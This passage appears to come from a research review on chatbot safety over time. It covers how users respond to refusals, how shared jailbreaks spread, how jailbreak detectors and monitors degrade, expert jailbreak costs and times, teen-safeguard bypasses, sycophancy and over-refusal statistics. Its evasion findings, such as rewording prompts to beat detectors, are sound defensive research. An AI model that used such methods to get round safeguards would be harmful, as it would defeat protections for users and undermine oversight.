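A shift towards personal subjects explains only part of the rise, because the rate also went up within the riskiest subjects. New models may have contributed, since the increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rate rose over several months, and a change in the model alone should have produced a sudden jump.

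The rise could also come from a change in which conversations people rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential and 300 are complaints about basic mistakes. If a better model halves the complaints, those 50 are now out of 850, and the rate rises from 5% to 5.9% even though no one has changed how they talk to Claude about their life. This can also happen within a single subject, so the rise within subjects does not rule it out.

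More of the rated conversations also involved vulnerable users, such as people in a crisis. Either more vulnerable people were giving feedback, or existing users had become more willing to talk about their problems. Other studies have mixed results on whether users become more willing to do this. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), an experimental study, found that one group of users reported being more comfortable seeking personal help and social support from AI. In the six-wave survey, which covered much of the same period as the ratings, people became less willing to disclose things to AI.

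Sharma and colleagues did not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they can't separate changes in individual users from changes in who was using Claude or rating it. Anthropic says in its summary that it "can't pinpoint why" the rate rose. Given the Copilot study, a change in the user population is a serious possibility, but that study did not measure emotional or moral dependence, which may develop differently from prompting habits.

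Anthropic reports that its newer models are less sycophantic on fixed tests, meaning they are less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophantic agreement was the most common way Claude risked distorting someone's view of reality. Yet while sycophancy was falling, a related problem became more common in rated conversations. The newer models might still have made any given conversation less harmful, and changes in who used them or in the feedback users gave could have hidden the improvement.

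### Favourable ratings and what they could teach a model

Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. Ratings fell well below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

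Chatbots and their users could adapt to each other in harmful ways. Developers often train chatbots with a preference model, which predicts which of several answers people would like best. If a chatbot's training rewards flattering assessments, the chatbot will give more of them, and users may come to ask for them more often.

Sharma and colleagues tested one such preference model on 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up to 32 answers to each prompt and let the preference model pick the best. This did not change the share of disempowering answers much, even though the preference model's developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

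### Emotional reliance over weeks and a year

Experiments on emotional reliance give better evidence about causes because researchers can randomly assign each person a chatbot. Fang and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomized trial that varied the type of conversation and whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. According to the summary in *The User-In-Context Framework*, both factors affected how emotionally dependent people became and how problematic their use became. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start, or found it more socially attractive, tended to become more dependent.

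*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a British experiment that adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated the results on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend". In the next two studies, 1,506 people were exposed to the chatbot once, and 2,028 signed up for repeated exposure. As the title states, the effects depended on both the dose and the exposure. A test in which each person talks to a chatbot once may therefore be a poor guide to what happens after weeks of use.

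The longest follow-up is an observational study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It reports that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, through less interaction with other people. The result held whether or not the researchers included people who had stopped using chatbots, and they adjusted statistically for those who did not return. But participants chose for themselves whether to keep using a companion, and some may have done so because they were already withdrawing from friends.

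Of the 439 people who returned, 108 (about a quarter) no longer used chatbots. Hicke and Tomlinson's method compared people only on the days when they were active, so it would not have counted quitting as a change in behaviour. Habits can look very stable among the users who stay even while many others are leaving.

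## What users do when a chatbot refuses

A refusal rate measures single replies, but a user who gets a refusal can send the request again, reword it, give up or take it to another service. A model can therefore refuse nearly every message of a certain kind and still help many of the people who keep asking.

### From one reply to a determined user

Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests of some dangerous kind. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, the chance that k tries all fail is 0.95^k. That is 77% for five tries and 60% for ten, so about two in five users who tried ten times would get an answer.

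Total harm depends on how many people persist, even if the chatbot refuses 95% of attempts throughout. If 1,000 people each ask once, 50 get an answer. If a tenth of the other 950 try four more times, about 18 of them succeed and the total rises to 68. If all 950 do so, it rises to about 226.

The assumption of independent tries is usually wrong, though. The 5% may reflect differences between requests more than luck. At one extreme, the model always answers one request in 20 and always refuses the rest, so repeating a refused request never helps. If instead half of the requests never succeed and the other half have a 10% chance on each try, the average is still 5%, but 33% of users succeed within ten tries, compared with 40% under independence. Any such variation between requests lowers the share of users who succeed within ten tries.

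Whether a chatbot refuses a message can depend partly on chance, because chatbots normally choose their words partly at random. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found hundreds of pairs of near-identical messages in chatbot logs where the same model refused one and answered the other. In some pairs, the wording was identical.

A refusal can also make later refusals more likely. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), an automated attacker tried to steer chatbots into unsafe answers over five turns. It succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations but in only 6.64% of those where the model had refused the first message. The researchers attribute the gap to the refusal staying in the conversation and influencing later replies. Some of the gap probably arose because the requests that were refused immediately were harder to get answered. Starting a new chat would remove the earlier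 refusal's influence but wouldn't make the request any easier to get answered.

A user who learns from each refusal and rewords the request can have a better chance on the fifth try than on the first, and could do better than the calculation for independent tries predicts. The model may also change between tries. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, gave several models the same material every two weeks and found changes in refusals that the companies had not announced. A user who returns after a month may therefore succeed without rewording the request.

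### How people rate refusals

Most research on users' reactions to refusals has measured how much people dislike them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 Americans each rate eight chatbot replies. Each request came with a motive for the participant to imagine having. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material that could offend people.

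The chatbot's replies were a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of help with a safer topic, a partial answer or a full answer. The partial answer gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on, with no notice that anything was missing. Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was harmful. The other four replies all lowered ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, but partial answers lowered them less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive made hardly any difference on its own. However, participants were playing a role, and the refusal did not stop them from doing anything they needed to do.

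People also rarely preferred refusals when they had written the requests themselves. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers to their request and can pick the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, refusals on technical grounds (such as having no access to live data) won 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their comparisons with ordinary answers.

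Part of this penalty may reflect reasonable complaints about excessive caution. OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content, did not flag 70% of the requests that drew ethical refusals. These unflagged requests included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. But ethical refusals won only 11% of the time even when the tool flagged the request, compared with 7% when it did not. Refusals did better when they were longer or engaged with the topic of the request.

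Nahar, Lee and colleagues studied how people react when a chatbot refuses because it can't find a reliable answer (*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, 2026). Their 599 participants each saw replies to 18 factual questions. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were a mixture of correct and false answers. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied with refusals. They preferred false answers to refusals even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. People might react differently when a chatbot withholds something dangerous, because the alternative to that kind of refusal is not a false answer.

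Nahar and colleagues also varied how often people met a refusal, which the other two studies did not. When two of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When four were refusals, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. The study used only two stock reasons, so people who got four refusals saw each reason twice, and the reasons may have started to sound formulaic. A test that shows each person one well-explained refusal could therefore overstate how well regular users will receive it.

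All three studies measured satisfaction, and none recorded what users did after a refusal. Someone who gives a refusal the lowest score may close the window, while someone who minds less may reword the request five times. Pasch excluded conversations with more than one user message, partly because they might contain attempts to get round a refusal. That was sensible for measuring preferences, but it removed the behaviour most relevant to this section.

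### Whether people try again

Kireyev's chat logs come closest to a record of what users do after a refusal. They cover 15 models and come from two public datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users are not typical. Kireyev selected conversations whose first message showed some sign of risk, and compared what happened after a refusal with what happened after the same model answered a very similar message. Chance partly decides which users are refused, so the comparison works somewhat like an experiment. It could still mislead if the refused messages differed in a way the matching missed, such as containing a trace of a jailbreak.

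Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a reasonably precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of these, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was an 8-point rise, with a plausible range from a 6-point fall to a 22-point rise. Kireyev attributes the rise to persistent users who retried the refused request.

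Users may have reacted to refusals even though Kireyev found no clear effect on whether they continued. People continue after an answer because they have a follow-up question, but many who continue after a refusal are presumably pressing the same request, so an equal rate of continuing could conceal a lot of retrying. Users who leave may have given up, opened a new chat or gone to a different chatbot, and Kireyev's measure does not distinguish between these. It also ends with the user's next message, so it does not show whether the model then complies.

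Kireyev cites earlier research on chatbots in which about 45% of users' long-term departures came just after a single failure to make progress. Those failures were not specifically refusals, and the figure doesn't show where the users went.

For some requests, giving up is a bad outcome. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 mental health professionals and 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom had met a refusal, then interviewed 16 of the 53. They argue that a refusal should be judged as a sequence, from what the person expected to what happens to them afterwards, including whether a suggested source of help was useful. Someone in distress who stops asking looks the same in the logs as someone who abandons a plan to hurt people. The formula for harm leaves out harm to the person who gives up, because it counts only harmful outputs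 and a refusal is not one.

No published study seems to give the share of refused users who retry, succeed, stop or switch to another service. A developer could count retries and successes in its own records if it linked each account's conversations. Switching is harder to observe, and measuring it would probably require volunteers who let researchers record their use of every chatbot for some months. Without this data, nobody can say how much of a high refusal rate remains once users respond to it.

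### Testing ChatGPT for Teens

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds, with several safeguards that a motivated teenager might want to avoid. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age in that range or its system estimates that they are under 18. The teen version has tighter limits on material about self-harm, violence, eating disorders and sex, and is barred from using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence. Study Mode guides students through homework with questions, and students who seem to be taking a shortcut get reminders to use it. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours for Study Mode and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

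In October, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families, rated the product an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s. Its testers had sent more than 4,000 prompts from test accounts, about half before the launch and half after. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the group's report on the tests, found that ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. In some violent role-plays, however, it stated a limit and then continued the scene. A grader who looked only for the wording of a refusal would have counted those replies as safe.

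Other safeguards were easy to get past. With Study Mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, even though the homework reminder appeared in 91% of them. Before the launch, it completed the assignment in about 80% of runs. Testers could leave a parent's scheduled study hours by slightly editing their message. Over seven days, they also sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Some of the prompts stated that the user was 13, but the system never moved those accounts to the teen version. A teenager who gives a false age when signing up may therefore avoid the teen protections altogether, without having to get around a refusal.

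Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a crisis resource. After the new teen settings launched, the share of replies to these prompts that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, while the share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the settings may not have caused these changes.

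OpenAI disputes the results, mainly those on parental alerts. The testers had explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI told Marketplace (*ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds*, 2026) that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". It told the Youth AI Safety Institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and later added this to its help pages. The institute stood by its interpretation and replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but did not say how many. OpenAI's objection considerably weakens the finding on alerts, but does not affect the findings on completed homework or accounts registered to adults. ABC News' *Some guardrails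 on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

These results come from testers who worked from prepared prompts and personas, and one persona's instructions included asking a refused question again under a series of pretexts. They show that a user can get around the safeguards with little effort, but not how many teenagers try to. The before-and-after comparison of the launch is a static evaluation, since it used the same prompts both times. To learn whether teenagers adapt, researchers would need to know how often teenagers switch Study Mode off, whether they do so more over time, and how many sign up as adults. OpenAI presumably has some of this information, but the institute says the company has published no safety data on individual features.

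Switching to another chatbot after a refusal could also matter. In a survey by the institute, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot but only 40% mentioned ChatGPT, so a sizeable minority apparently already use other chatbots.

### What partial answers and explanations give away

A less frustrating refusal might give people with harmless purposes less reason to work around it. If a nurse asks about a lethal dose and the model explains only in general terms what makes the drug dangerous, that may be all she needs. But someone who wants the exact detail the model withheld still has a reason to work around the refusal.

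The ratings in Zheng and colleagues' experiment fit this distinction. Whatever their motive, participants preferred partial answers to the other alternatives to a full answer, but partial answers lowered ratings more among participants with a harmful motive than among those with a harmless one. If behaviour follows the ratings, partial answers would discourage workarounds most among the people who pose the least danger. That could still be useful, because users who never need to reword innocent requests don't learn how to do it, and repeated rewording would become a clearer sign of misuse.

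A partial answer reveals more information than a flat refusal does, and a patient user might collect several and put them together. Whether the combined information is dangerous depends on the subject. The satisfaction studies can't measure that risk, because none of their participants were trying to do anything harmful.

Partial answers like those Zheng and colleagues tested also hide that something is missing. This may help against a bad actor, who gets no clear signal to try again, but an honest user could mistake a vague answer about medication for a complete one. A chatbot can admit the gap without necessarily losing much goodwill. In Pasch's data, answers that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of comparisons with ordinary answers, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. The requests behind the two kinds of reply probably differed in risk, so the wording may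 not explain all of that difference.

Explaining a refusal has a different weakness. Once users know why the model refused, they can supply missing context, whether real or invented. Naming the possible harm ("this could injure someone") probably reveals less than identifying the part of the message that caused the refusal. No study described here has tested whether users reword their requests more successfully after an explained refusal.

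Partial answers also make refusal rates harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues class them as a form of refusal, but another grader could reasonably count them as compliance. If a developer replaced flat refusals with partial answers, its reported refusal rate would depend on the definition, so it would do better to grade what information the replies contain.

Training doesn't currently favour partial answers. The nine models that Zheng and colleagues examined seldom gave them, and reward models, which score replies during training, often ranked them below every other kind of refusal. Training directly on users' preferences would be worse, because people prefer full answers even when a request is harmful, and prefer false answers to an admission of ignorance. A developer that followed those preferences closely would gradually train its model to stop refusing, even when refusal is justified.

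An experiment on how a chatbot refuses would be easier to defend than one on whether it refuses, because the second, as Kireyev points out, means deliberately answering risky requests. A developer could refuse the same requests for everyone, randomly assign users a refusal with or without an explanation, and count how many reword the request, how many of those succeed, and how many leave. Existing logs might provide a first estimate, because models already vary the wording of their refusals by chance.

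## How shared jailbreaks spread and how detectors age

If someone finds a jailbreak and keeps it private, the harm is limited to what that person asks for. Once the wording is posted online, anyone can paste it into a chatbot, including people who would have given up after one refusal. Universal jailbreaks are the most useful to share because they work with many harmful requests, so people who copy one only have to add their own request.

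In the formula for harm, sharing changes D, the mix of requests, even if the model and most of its users stay the same. Suppose 10,000 people a month ask for something dangerous and 1% of them, or 100, get an answer. One person then publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and 500 of the 10,000 copy it. About 250 of those get an answer, along with 95 of the other 9,500, so the total rises from 100 to 345. Almost nobody has become more skilled, because the 500 only learned where to find the jailbreak. A static evaluation run before the post would have measured a 1% failure rate, and repeating it afterwards with the same requests would give the same result.

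The total also depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working. If it is used once on the first day and use doubles daily, there are 31 uses in five days and 1,023 in ten, so a developer who blocks it after five days instead of ten prevents 97% of the ten-day total. Real growth would eventually slow, but a fix prevents the most uses while a jailbreak is still spreading.

Much of this sharing was public in the first year after ChatGPT's launch. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that 803 accounts had posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of these accounts (79%) shared only one prompt, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. Most of the prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord until August 2023, but from September about three quarters appeared on websites that collect prompts. These figures are now dated, and they count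 the people who posted jailbreaks, not those who copied them.

### A detector trained on one month of attacks

Many chatbots have a separate detector, a smaller model that reads each message and blocks suspected jailbreaks. Developers can retrain a detector far more often than the chatbot. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a detector goes out of date without retraining.

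Piet's team needed dated messages, which chatbot companies rarely publish for privacy reasons, so they assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023. The ordinary requests came from WildChat. About 900 jailbreaks came from the collection by Shen and colleagues, which the team relabelled because many entries worked for only one purpose. The other 3,000 came from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on whether they worked.

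The JailbreakChat part is a simulation. Archived copies of the site showed votes but not how often anyone used each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues used the votes to estimate how each one spread. They treated a jailbreak as new on the day its popularity peaked, then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. For each draw, they used a virtual coin toss to decide whether the user was a novice or experienced.

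Let v be a jailbreak's upvotes minus its downvotes, and v′ the rate at which v is rising. A novice picks the jailbreak with probability v/Σv and an experienced user with probability v′/Σv′, where the sums run over all jailbreaks on the site that day and negative values count as zero. If the site has only two jailbreaks, an old one with 900 net votes that gains 10 a day and a newer one with 100 that gains 30 a day, novices pick the old one 90% of the time and experienced users pick it 25% of the time. The researchers then attached a different harmful request to each jailbreak they drew.

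This is a reasonable guess at how jailbreaks spread, but all 3,000 draws come from just 76 texts. The repeated wording probably makes jailbreaks easier to detect than they would be among real users who edit what they copy. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023. If so, later changes in this part of the data mostly reflect shifts in the popularity of existing jailbreaks rather than new ones.

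Piet and colleagues trained the detector, a small language model, on the first month of data and set it to block no more than 0.1% of ordinary messages. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months, so a test in the first month would have greatly understated its later miss rate.

The limit on false alarms has to be strict because jailbreaks are rare. If 1,000 of a million messages are jailbreaks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% blocks 999 harmless messages, about as many as the jailbreaks it catches. At 1%, it would block nearly 10,000.

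### Retraining on the detector's own labels

Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on labels it had produced itself, because having people label every message would cost too much. The current version sorted the week's new messages into jailbreaks and ordinary requests. The researchers treated those labels as correct, added the messages to the training data, and trained a new version for the following week. After the first month, the method used no human labels.

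Over the whole period, the fixed detector missed an average of about 4% of jailbreaks and the retrained one missed 0.3%, both at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Retraining with the correct label for every message did no better.

A detector can improve by learning from its own labels because a new jailbreak usually resembles older ones. The detector recognises the familiar parts and labels the message correctly, and the next version then learns the unfamiliar parts too. That version can recognise a later jailbreak that shares only those newer parts. Over many weeks, the detector can keep up even as the attacks become very different from the original ones, as long as each change is small enough for it to get nearly all the labels right.

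Retraining a detector on its own labels fails when jailbreaks change suddenly. If a jailbreak is unlike anything in the training data, the detector labels it harmless, and the next version learns that label. Piet and colleagues tested their retrained detector on two families of automatically generated attacks absent from its training data. Among attacks that had drawn a harmful answer, it caught 10% of one family and 14% of the other. The researchers did not add these attacks to the weekly retraining, but if they had, the detector would have mislabeled about nine in ten of them as harmless.

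Self-labelling also did much worse when the detector started with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month. It could not reach a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so the comparison below allows 0.3%.

| Jailbreaks missed, starting from one week of data | Retrained weekly | Retrained monthly | Retrained every two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's own labels | 2.7% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Correct labels | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
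| No retraining | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels did not help when updates were two months apart. At a 1% false-alarm rate, it was slightly worse than no retraining, though the researchers ran each of these experiments only once. A detector that started with a full month of data did as well with monthly updates as with weekly ones, at least in the final month. Good initial training therefore seems to matter more than very frequent updates, provided that attacks change as slowly as they did in this data.

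### A monitor for unfamiliar attacks

Piet and colleagues built a second system for attacks that the detector would not recognise. It tests what a message does, regardless of how it looks. When a moderation tool flags one of the chatbot's answers as harmful, the system separates the reusable part of the user's message from the specific request. It then combines the reusable part with ten other harmful requests, each for a different type of harm, and sends the resulting messages to a small test model. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system reports a universal jailbreak. A message that works for only one purpose would produce the same type of harm each time, so it would not reach five.

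This monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It was less accurate than the retrained detector on familiar attacks, but it did not get worse over the ten months. On the two unfamiliar families, it caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks. It starts only after the chatbot has given a harmful answer, so it can't stop the first use of a new jailbreak. It also raises too many false alarms for its flags to be used to retrain the detector automatically. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add new attacks to the detector's training data.

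The study assumes that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to evade it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past the chatbots' own safeguards, and none of them had a message blocked by this detector. If a company had deployed it, they would have had a reason to keep changing their wording until the detector missed it. The attacks might then have changed too fast for self-labelling to keep up.

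Shen and colleagues found that a safeguard could be fragile in this way. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, about 71% of the jailbreak prompts they tested worked less than a tenth of the time. But when they changed a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts, the success rate of those prompts rose from 48% to 86%. The slow change that Piet and colleagues measured is therefore probably close to a best case. Piet and colleagues also left out attacks that take several messages or serve only one purpose, which may change at a different pace.

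### How long experts need to defeat current safeguards

More recent evidence comes mainly from experts who attack products on purpose. By December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But some systems took much more effort to jailbreak than earlier ones. The report compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours for the second's.

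The 10-minute attack used a public weakness, while the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak. The second system had therefore blocked the easiest option for an unskilled attacker, which is to copy someone else's work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. But a novice who obtained the expert's jailbreak could skip that work.

Protection also varies within a single product. The talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. More capable models are not reliably safer either. In results from a public attack competition, AISI found that differences in capability explained less than 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort companies put into them.

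The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later developed a universal jailbreak for hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, similar to the earlier 7-hour result. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Because OpenAI arranged this testing before launch, six hours may understate the effort needed to jailbreak the released product.

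*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the American research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates how much an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The researchers built a toolkit that automatically combines known attack methods. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every domain they tested, and $24 was enough for hacking alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

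Someone has to pay that price only once, so if 1,000 people used a jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find, the cost would be $14 each. But wide sharing makes the developer more likely to notice and block the jailbreak, so a person who has spent $14,000 has a reason to keep it private. The most expensive jailbreaks may therefore reach few people but last a long time, and they would be missing from public collections like the one Piet and colleagues used.

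Fixed collections can also make a model look safer than it is. According to *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the two models almost completely withstood fixed ways of disguising a request, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's replies. Adapting an attack may not take much patience, because software can do it. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

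### How quickly developers respond

Developers now search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and planned to continue the search after release. When someone reports a jailbreak, the company reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, it also retested the jailbreaks from earlier rounds. This retest is a static evaluation. It is useful against people who copy old jailbreaks, because they send much the same text that was tested, but it offers less assurance against someone who invents a new one.

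OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra failed to refuse about a fifth as many requests as Sol did, so attackers would need almost five times as many attempts to get the same number past it, if their attempts resembled the test. Sol's 59% can be consistent with its strong result on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because OpenAI's figure appears to measure only the model's own refusals, and the product has further filters that can stop a request the model would have answered.

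Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives some idea of how long a fix can take. The company released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls because researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew the model for all users. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by 30 June the company had trained a new classifier, an automated filter, that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

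Those 18 days are not a typical response time. The model was offline, so nobody could use the jailbreak in the meantime, and Anthropic was also working with the government to get the controls lifted. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique. Anthropic argues that the technique was minor, because much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Both companies have set up round-the-clock teams to handle reported jailbreaks, but neither announcement gives the usual time from report to fix.

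People also disagree about what deserves an urgent fix. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* describes a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch, which Anthropic rejected. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with industry partners. It adds up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that is already public gets the full score for ease of finding, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero. A jailbreak's severity score can therefore rise when someone posts it, even though the model has not changed.

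Quick fixes can inconvenience ordinary users. Fable 5's new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests than the old one. In the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced these false alarms below their level at Fable 5's original launch, though the safeguards still triggered more often than those of Opus 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

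FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, which would make the weakest widely available model matter most. That is plausible, especially when one model on the leaderboard costs $58 to break and another more than $14,000, but neither the leaderboard nor the other tests record what real offenders do when a safeguard stops them.

### Removing dangerous material from training

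Detectors and trained refusals offer little protection for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI notes that users can cheaply remove such a model's refusals and switch off any separate filters, and that the developer can't patch copies already downloaded. Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before users modify them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, its safeguards did not stop it from helping with hacking.

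Moonshot tried to make the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less able to carry out cyberattacks by removing material about them from its training data. A shared jailbreak can't unlock a skill that a model lacks, so this safeguard doesn't depend on how users word their requests.

The removal had a limited effect. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the removal solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. One likely reason is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. AISI had found early evidence that removing harmful data could work without damaging useful abilities,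 but considered it unclear how precise or effective the method would be in practice.

The removal may still have achieved Moonshot's stated aim of not extending what freely available models can do. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have beaten that by almost five points without the removal, but the released version scored below it. An attacker who wanted the higher-scoring model could download DeepSeek's.

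Users can also make up for a model's missing skills with better tools. When AISI improved the instructions and software around one leading model, its score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. That is about as much as Moonshot's removal had taken away, but the match is a coincidence because AISI used a different model and different tasks. Attackers can make similar improvements around a model they have downloaded, and they can also train it further on the material that Moonshot left out.

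## What happens to users' habits when the model is updated

When a developer retrains a model to make it more resistant to attacks, or just more capable, the new version also goes to people who have learned where the old one goes wrong. Unlike in most of the earlier cases, the danger here is that users won't change their habits. For example, an accountant may know that a chatbot gets sales tax right but makes mistakes about depreciation, so she copies its answers on sales tax and checks them on depreciation. If an update fixes depreciation but introduces mistakes about sales tax, she will copy the new mistakes and keep checking the answers that are now right.

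### A more accurate model and a worse team

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that an update can be more or less compatible with users' experience. The researchers built a platform called CAJA, on which a person plays an abstract game with advice from an AI. The participants had never played the game, so the results depended mainly on how well they learned when to trust the AI. According to *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), another version of the same work, an update could make the AI more accurate and still make the team perform worse if the AI made new errors in situations where players had learned to rely on it.

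Bansal's team measured the problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means that the update introduced no new errors.

In a hypothetical example, the old model is right on 80 of 100 cases. The user knows which kinds of case it gets wrong, overrides it on the other 20 and gets 18 of them right, so the team scores 98. The new model is right on 85 cases, but 10 of its 15 errors fall among the 80 that the old model got right. A user with the old habits still accepts the model's answers on those 80 cases, where only 70 are now right, and overrides it on the other 20, again getting 18 right. The team's score falls to 88, although the model's accuracy has risen by five points. Compatibility, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right, is 70/80, or 0.875. This is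 only slightly above the 0.85 expected if the two versions' errors were unrelated, which is the new model's overall accuracy.

The user is as careful as before but now catches only 30% of the model's errors, down from 90%. Only 5 of the new model's 15 errors are in the cases the user still checks, and the user corrects 4.5 of those on average.

The team's score after the update depends on what the user does next. The table assumes the user gets 90% of cases right when deciding alone.

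| User's response to the new model | Team score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old habits | 88 |
| Accepts every answer | 85 |
| Keeps the old checks and adds the 10 cases with new errors | 97 |
| Learns exactly where the new model is wrong | 98.5 |

Even perfect relearning raises the result only half a point above the original 98, while keeping the old habits lowers it by ten points. So each case handled with the old habits cancels the benefit of 20 cases handled after relearning. If developers update the model often, users may never make up the loss.

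### Training a model to avoid new errors

Bansal and colleagues found that ordinary training did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors:

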